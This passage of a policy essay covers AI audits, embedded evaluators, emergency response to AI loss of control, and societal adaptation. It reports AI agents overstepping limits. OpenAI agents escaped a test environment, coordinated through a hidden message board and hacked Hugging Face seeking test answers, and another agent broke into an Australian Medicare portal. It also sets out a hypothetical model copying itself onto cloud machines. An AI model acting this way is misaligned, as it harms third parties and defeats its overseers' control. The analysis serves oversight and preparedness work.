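New York's authority is also narrow. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* explains that the Attorney General can sue large developers for missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that truthfully reported a dangerous model would have committed neither offence. The penalties are also small relative to revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, whereas the EU could fine it $600 million.

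New York is still hiring staff to read the reports. Its new oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the appointee was previously the top lawyer at a compliance software company and that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law. Anthropic alone moved more than 100 additional people into safety and security work that autumn. New York has tried to make up for its smaller staff with a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, which will test advanced systems and help review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the centre and the Illinois audit requirement, which goes further than anything in New York's law or SB 53.

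Congress may replace some of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to outside verification, but its original text would also have barred states from adding duties in those areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which improves the revised bill's chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate proposal from a group of business leaders to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

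### How an independent audit would work

A small regulator can rely on auditors to check more than its own staff could. If a developer claims that its staff can stop any training run within 30 minutes, an auditor who can only send prompts to the finished model cannot test the claim. She needs access to the shutdown records and the engineers on duty, and permission to call an unannounced drill.

She also needs a standard, such as success in 19 drills out of 20, or she and the company will argue about whether 32 minutes is close enough. She should be independent, with no other contracts that the company could cancel if it disliked her findings. Her report should state what she tested, what the company withheld and when the findings expire, such as when engineers replace the shutdown software. A failed audit should have a consequence. A regulator might forbid new training runs until the company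 passes, or an insurer might withdraw its cover.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, has worked on audits of this kind since he left. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a whole company, not just one model. A company might have good safeguards on its public product but leave its model weights easy to steal, and a favourable report on the product alone would then be accurate but misleading.

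They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Partial view of key systems, training logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
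| 3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Possibly late 2027 |

The later dates assumed prompt and significant investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the leading ones. These audits can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Only level 4 is meant to rule out serious deception, and a treaty between rival states would probably need that assurance.

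Even an honest and well-informed auditor has limited tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as testing moves from single models to groups of agents. It is much harder for an auditor to establish that a model would never try to escape than to establish that a shutdown drill took 28 minutes.

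Auditors' financial incentives are a further weakness. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that banks paid to assess packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another, so agencies that kept their standards risked losing business. Scholl notes that these agencies held government certification, as AI auditors would under some current proposals.

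Brundage and colleagues propose to prevent this with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. These measures would make a lenient auditor easier to punish, but the company would still pay the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

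California's two new laws address part of this by setting standards for verification organisations and creating a registry of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether to require developers to let evaluators in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

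### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access like an employee's, and can follow a model through training instead of receiving it just before release. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit such evaluators, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

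METR's arrangement is stronger. Since October, six of its employees have had Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. This access goes well beyond level 1 but falls short of the full view that level 3 requires. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

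OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months to check four claims. Two of these are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

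These are serious questions, but the access is much narrower than an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and may speak only to certain staff. Transluce, another of the four, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Zvi considers an evaluator's main job. He welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

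The arrangement also relies on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, safety researchers who saw this happen may be slower to volunteer information.

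### The White House accord and an industry-funded standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

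The accord's advantage over the state laws is speed. Within about three months of signing, the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. New York's RAISE Act will have taken more than a year to come into effect after the governor first signed it in December 2025.

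The accord gives its auditors almost no authority. They report to a committee of the company's own board, and a company that ignored them would break its promise but not the law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". One example of what that could involve is a draft federal bill from June, which would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, given those auditors full access to records, staff and systems, and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

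Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, which could pay for expertise that New York's office can't afford. If the body collected a common levy and assigned the auditors itself, no developer could switch to a more lenient auditor, which would remove the incentive that corrupted the credit ratings. But the companies that fund it may expect to shape its standards, and a rule that suits the largest developers could keep out their rivals.

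Industry funding does not necessarily make an oversight body ineffective. The American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies is funded largely by fees from those companies, but a government agency approves its rules, and the board can bar accounting firms from auditing listed companies. Brundage and colleagues model their auditor of auditors on that board. An industry-funded body without similar backing would have much the same weakness as the accord.

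### The case against early rules

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but oppose detailed rules because they expect legislators to choose the wrong ones. In February 2026 Ball observed that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models, but in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he opposed imposing any at that point because he doubted policymakers could design them well. If specialists can't yet say which tests predict a model's behaviour, a law that names particular tests may make companies spend money on the wrong ones for years. Even the threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated, because a more efficient training method might produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

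Colorado is the best example for critics of broad AI laws. It passed one in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But the privacy group EPIC objects that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties also suggests that broad rules are harder to apply than to pass.

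The other objection is cost. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers to handle dozens of state laws, so the rules protect the incumbents they were meant to restrain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

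The argument about start-ups is weak against the frontier laws, because their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These laws also leave most technical choices to companies, but require them to publish their own safety plans and report what goes wrong, which gives legislators the evidence they would need to write better rules later. Differing reporting deadlines are inconvenient, but a company that reports every incident within New York's time limit will also meet California's. Conflicting definitions are harder to reconcile. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, raised that problem at a debate in December.

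Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. The United States had no federal standard in June 2026, and by Ball's account officials responded to a frightening model by restricting releases without criteria, which was worse for developers than a clear rule would have been. Ball wrote that month that it had been a mistake to treat modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic AI risk.

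In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a public backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. They would limit early rules to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and choose measures that cost little if the danger never appears. Incident reporting and expert staff easily meet that standard. Colorado's original AI law and the EU's duties for high-risk AI are harder to justify this way, because they apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or assess loans.

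## Government response to an AI emergency

Audits and reporting laws work over weeks or months, but a government must also be able to act within hours when an AI system is causing serious harm or is about to. Somebody has to detect the problem, report it, establish who is in charge, contain the damage, restore what was lost and learn from what went wrong.

Governments have some experience preparing for urgent threats without knowing the details in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government by Wasil and colleagues, points to counter-terrorism, pandemic planning and cybersecurity. In 2026, two incidents involving OpenAI's agents tested parts of an emergency response. Neither was a catastrophe, but news of both was slow to reach the people who needed it.

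### The six steps

In the earlier example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Its developer notices at hour 12, and at hour 48 the copies start to spread from two large providers in one country to small ones abroad. The table lists what each step of the response would require.

| Step | Information | Authority | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Which rented machines are running an unfamiliar large model | Permission for providers to inspect suspicious jobs | Monitoring at developers and cloud providers |
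| Report | What the model can do, when it left, where the known copies are | A legal duty to tell the government by a deadline | A contact point with staff on duty day and night |
| Put someone in charge | Which agencies and countries the event affects | A plan that names one lead official and a deputy | Secure lines and current phone numbers |
| Contain | Which data centres hold copies | Power to order providers to stop particular machines | A tested way to stop them all at once |
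| Recover | What the copies changed or stole | Power to make owners check their systems | Clean backups and new passwords |
| Learn | Complete logs from the developer and providers | Power to demand evidence and publish findings | Investigators who can interpret the logs |

The government in this example learns of the escape only because the developer noticed it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND Europe study, finds that early warning depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Experts disagree about which model capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because people can run and modify them unobserved. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, common criteria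 for detecting it, and government tracking of computing resources.

Once the developer knows about the escape, an engineer has to decide whether to report it to the government. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate. A simple rule might be that any copy of a frontier model outside its developer's control meets the threshold, however briefly it exists. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise the alarm themselves, which would help if managers preferred to wait.

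The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. Wasil and colleagues suggest creating a route for credible warnings to reach senior national security officials, and having advisers who can brief those officials quickly. Without a plan, the cyber agency, the police, the national AI institute and the armed forces could each reasonably assume that another of them was leading. The lead official would also need counterparts abroad, because after 48 hours some of the machines would be outside her country's jurisdiction.

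Wasil and colleagues ask what a government would need to know for containment, such as the location of major data centres, and what it would need to be able to do, such as shut one down quickly. They leave both questions for later research. In the example, the official would have both providers freeze the machines at the same moment, because a copy still running could react to the loss of the others. Freezing a machine also preserves evidence that deleting the copy would destroy.

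Delay makes all this harder. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, there would be 64 times as many at hour 48 as at hour 12. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough.

Recovery would start with restoring service to customers whose machines the providers froze. Those customers would have to replace any passwords the model could have read and check for backdoors. Nobody could prove that no copy of the model survived, so the government would have to decide in advance what evidence would justify ending the emergency, such as 30 days of searching without finding any sign of one. Investigators could then determine why the model escaped and whether the response plan worked.

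### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. During the test, its agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

The first signs had come two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store. By late May, one of the company's teams had seen an agent using these notes as a message board and agents reaching the internet, which they were not supposed to do. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, closed the gaps they knew about and later let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand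 its importance.

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test, and they extended their access over the following days. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, and staff connected that activity with the attack the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

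It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify the source, four days after the victim publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had part of the information it needed in May, but only one team had it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

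Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI was monitoring much of its other work, but not these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI has used this incident to improve its monitors.

Hugging Face could see an intruder but didn't know who had sent it. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious. A victim can't easily tell a runaway test from a criminal using a similar model. The difference matters because a developer can stop its own test within minutes, while police may need months to find a criminal. A government contact point could shorten the search by asking every frontier developer at once whether its models were active on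 the victim's systems.

Containment was much easier than it would be in the running example. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop the tests and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. If the model had copied its weights to rented machines, the copies would have kept running after the tests stopped.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Their analysis concentrates on how the agents used their message board to work together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May or the discovery on 19 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of why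 it reacted late. An investigator with legal powers could have chosen to examine those events too.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

OpenAI had given the agent a task about public medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregated figures and no individual medical histories, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The government's systems did not detect the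 intrusion.

Emails later released to parliament show how the time was spent. Information Age dates the break-in to 19 June because it uses Australian time. The table keeps the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
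| Email to the first time staff looked at it | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Email to the national signals agency's cyber centre | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found its agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which helps to explain why it took so long to detect. The delay in notifying the government is harder to excuse, because the company already had a record of the incident. It then wrote to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable".

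The government added delays of its own. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email in a daily mailbox check and began validating the flaw after the weekend. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute waited nine days. In the running example, officials have 36 hours before the copies spread abroad. If the developer's warning sat in that mailbox for as long as the email did, they would have half an hour left when somebody first looked at it.

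A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under New York's 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, three days after it recorded the break-in. Australia would have learned of the break-in 26 days sooner, but still 58 days after it happened. Faster detection by either OpenAI or the government would have saved more time.

At the end of September the Australian government told its departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations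 but not the findings, so other countries that want to copy the measures can't check whether they address what went wrong.

Albanese went further than the review and promised mandatory reporting and an AI regulator that could impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, the review creates no new duty and sets no starting date. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

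The review also raises the option of a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable for wrongdoing it did not take reasonable steps to stop, even if no manager intended it. That could matter here because OpenAI says the break-in was unintentional, and laws against hacking often require intent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. A prosecution would at least show whether those laws cover an agent that nobody told to break in.

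### What crisis games can show

Real incidents are too rare and too mild to test most parts of a government's response, so planners also use games. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players act as senior officials facing a crisis in which AI has advanced faster than the institutions meant to govern it. Many of the exercises simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's principals, who must recommend a response to the president.

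RAND drew lessons from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game followed one of five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to devise an immediate response and a longer-term one. RAND then used their feedback to identify the capabilities and prepared plans that players thought a government would need if it faced a loss of public trust, economic stability and technical control.

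*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players of Robot Insurgency, an earlier game in the series, prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The first and third priorities correspond to failures in the real cases. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the attackers, and Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it.

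*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. These sessions are useful even if the scenario never happens, because officials who have argued during a game over who is in charge may settle the matter before an emergency.

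A crisis simulation can reveal that two ministries both expect to lead, or that nobody in the room knows whether the law lets them close a data centre. It can't show how likely the scenario is, because its designers chose the scenario. It also can't show whether a shutdown order would work, since no machines are involved, or whether ministers would be as decisive if a mistake could kill people. Participants' recommendations afterwards are informed opinion, and spending two hours without a plan may well make them more likely to recommend having one.

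According to Girven, who works on the series at RAND, the team had run 52 games in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. The format also leaves out some of the most important failures of 2026. Players start around a table, already knowing about the crisis, whereas the warning about Medicare took nine days to reach that stage. A more demanding exercise would send an unannounced email to a public mailbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, when OpenAI's message arrived, and measure how long it took to reach a minister.

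Developers also need regular exercises, as Somani and colleagues recommend. A joint exercise could test the connection between company and government, where the Medicare response lost at least 29 days.

### False alarms and the abuse of emergency powers

A government that can quickly close a whole data centre to stop an escaped AI model could use the same power to silence its critics. Large cloud providers host newspapers and the websites of opposition parties, along with hospital records and payment systems. Few outsiders would have the information to dispute the official reason for a closure.

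Leaders have declared emergencies on weak grounds before. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Within three hours, members of parliament had gathered and voted to end it. They could do this because the constitution gave them the power and they managed to enter the building. An AI emergency would be harder to contest, because legislators can't judge for themselves whether a model has escaped, as they can with rebels in the streets.

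Honest mistakes are also likely, because real escapes should be very rare compared with ordinary computing jobs. Suppose cloud providers run a million large jobs a month, one of which is an escaped model, and a detector catches 99 per cent of escapes but wrongly flags one ordinary job in 1,000. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so each alarm would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If a second, independent check were equally accurate, a job flagged by both would have about a 50 per cent chance of being an escaped model.

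Governments have reason to match the strength of their action to the strength of the evidence. After the first alarm, a provider could freeze one job for an hour, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms in its own research follows the same principle. Closing a data centre should require much stronger evidence, because patients may depend on the records it holds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a government need not choose between doing nothing and declaring a full emergency.

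A false alarm does less harm if officials know how to cancel it. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. For an AI emergency, the government's plan should state who can restart the machines that were shut down and how quickly.

Existing emergency laws contain some protection against abuse. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. An AI law could also require each order to name the accounts or machines to be stopped, require a judge to review the order within a day or two, and provide compensation for customers who lost their service by mistake. Technical staff outside the ministry that issued the order could examine the evidence, even if most of it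 had to stay secret.

Vague emergency laws make officials more likely to abuse their powers or hesitate to use them. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of recommendations on Australian legislation, proposes naming "AI crises" in the law's explanatory notes alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. It also proposes explicitly including AI systems and models among critical data assets. These changes would give officials less reason to doubt their authority in the first hours of an emergency. But unless the law also defined an AI crisis, a minister could misuse the term, for example by applying it to a chatbot that was merely unpopular.

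Strong emergency powers depend on developers reporting incidents, but they can also discourage those reports. If a developer could lose the use of its data centre for a week after reporting that an AI had escaped, its managers would have a reason to delay the report while they investigated further. Legislators could reduce that temptation by penalising late reporting much more heavily than the incident itself, and by letting a developer that reports promptly carry out the first shutdown under official supervision.

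## Societal resilience to AI that is already in use

Emergency powers do little against an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. After that, the hospitals, power companies and election offices that the model might harm have to protect themselves.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of protection "adaptation", meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper compares it with adaptation to climate change, which limits the damage from a changing climate, while cutting emissions limits the change itself.

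They expect developers to become harder to control as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a causal chain of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. A developer or regulator can intervene at the first two stages by changing what a model can do or who gets it. Adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely; defence, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage when it does.

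The table follows one attack on a hospital along the chain.

| Link | What happens | Possible measure | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can break into computers | Train it to refuse such requests | Change to the model |
| Diffusion | The company publishes the weights | Delay publication | Limit on its spread |
| Use | A criminal gang directs the model at a hospital | Ban ransom payments, so that attacks earn less | Avoidance |
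| Initial harm | The model gets in through outdated software | Repair known flaws within hours | Defence |
| Impact | The gang locks the patient records and the hospital cancels operations | Restore the records from an offline backup | Remedy |

Punishing the gang would also count as avoidance. The penalty comes after the attack, but the threat of it discourages the next one.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose gangs attack the hospital ten times a year, one attack in five succeeds, and each successful attack leaves doctors without records for 48 hours. Doctors then lose access for an average of 96 hours a year (10 × 0.2 × 48). If the ransom ban halves the number of attacks, faster repairs halve their success rate, and better backups halve the recovery time, the average falls to 12 hours. If a new AI model then doubles both the number of attacks and their success rate, the average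 rises to 48 hours. Without the three measures, it would have risen to 384 hours.

The hospital also depends on other organisations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital could likewise restore its records in an hour and still have to cancel operations because its blood supplier was offline.

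### Resilience as the capacity to keep adapting

A hospital has to repeat this work because models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: assess the risks, assess the possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure how well they work. The results inform the next risk assessment.

Suppose the hospital's security staff read that a new model can exploit the software in their old X-ray machine. They compare the cost of replacing the machine with the cost of disconnecting it from the network, and choose to disconnect it. Then they hire testers to attack the network again. If the testers still get in, the staff repeat the process using what they have learned.

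Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ability to resist a shock, keep essential services going during it, recover afterwards and become less vulnerable to the next one. A hospital with excellent backups but nobody following developments in AI would recover well, yet lack resilience in the narrower sense.

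The cycle can break down at any step. The hospital can't assess a model it has never heard of, so it relies on developers and public institutes to publish their test results. AI's part in a harm is often indirect and harder to trace than the effect of smoking on health. Even with smoking, governments took decades to act after the danger was widely understood. Neither a hospital nor its government can fix some other problems alone, such as criminals operating from abroad.

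### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for such preparations an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, possibly shortly before any model has it, and ends when that capability becomes widely available.

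She objects to proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. Building the best model gets more expensive every year, she argues, but matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and they would still miss people.

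Suppose that on 1 January a closed model unexpectedly proves able to break into a common type of hospital software, and that an open-weight model matches it on 1 May. Hospitals need six months to repair their systems. If they start immediately, they will finish on 1 July, after two months of exposure. Spending January arguing about who will pay would extend the exposure to three months.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay wide release and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start sooner. In the example, either a two-month delay or two months' warning would eliminate the exposure.

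The pace of repairs also affects total exposure. If all 600 hospitals finish on 1 July, each is exposed for two months, for a total of 1,200 hospital-months. If they finish at a steady rate of 100 a month, only 200 are still unprotected on 1 May, and the total falls to 200 hospital-months. A health ministry could reduce the danger further by starting with the hospitals that treat the most emergencies.

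Defenders still face some risk during the buffer. Criminals might jailbreak the closed model or steal its weights, and attacks can also come from a developer's own agents, as the one on Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The lag varies between skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

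*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months on cyberattacks. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for older closed models with similar performance. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has few such simulations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's cyber index to the later GLM-5.3.

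| Source | Open-weight models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Leading models | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

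The estimates use different tests, so the higher figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't mean that the lag is growing again. A hospital would be unwise to plan on a lag of more than about four months.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American models at turning software flaws into attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such attacks.

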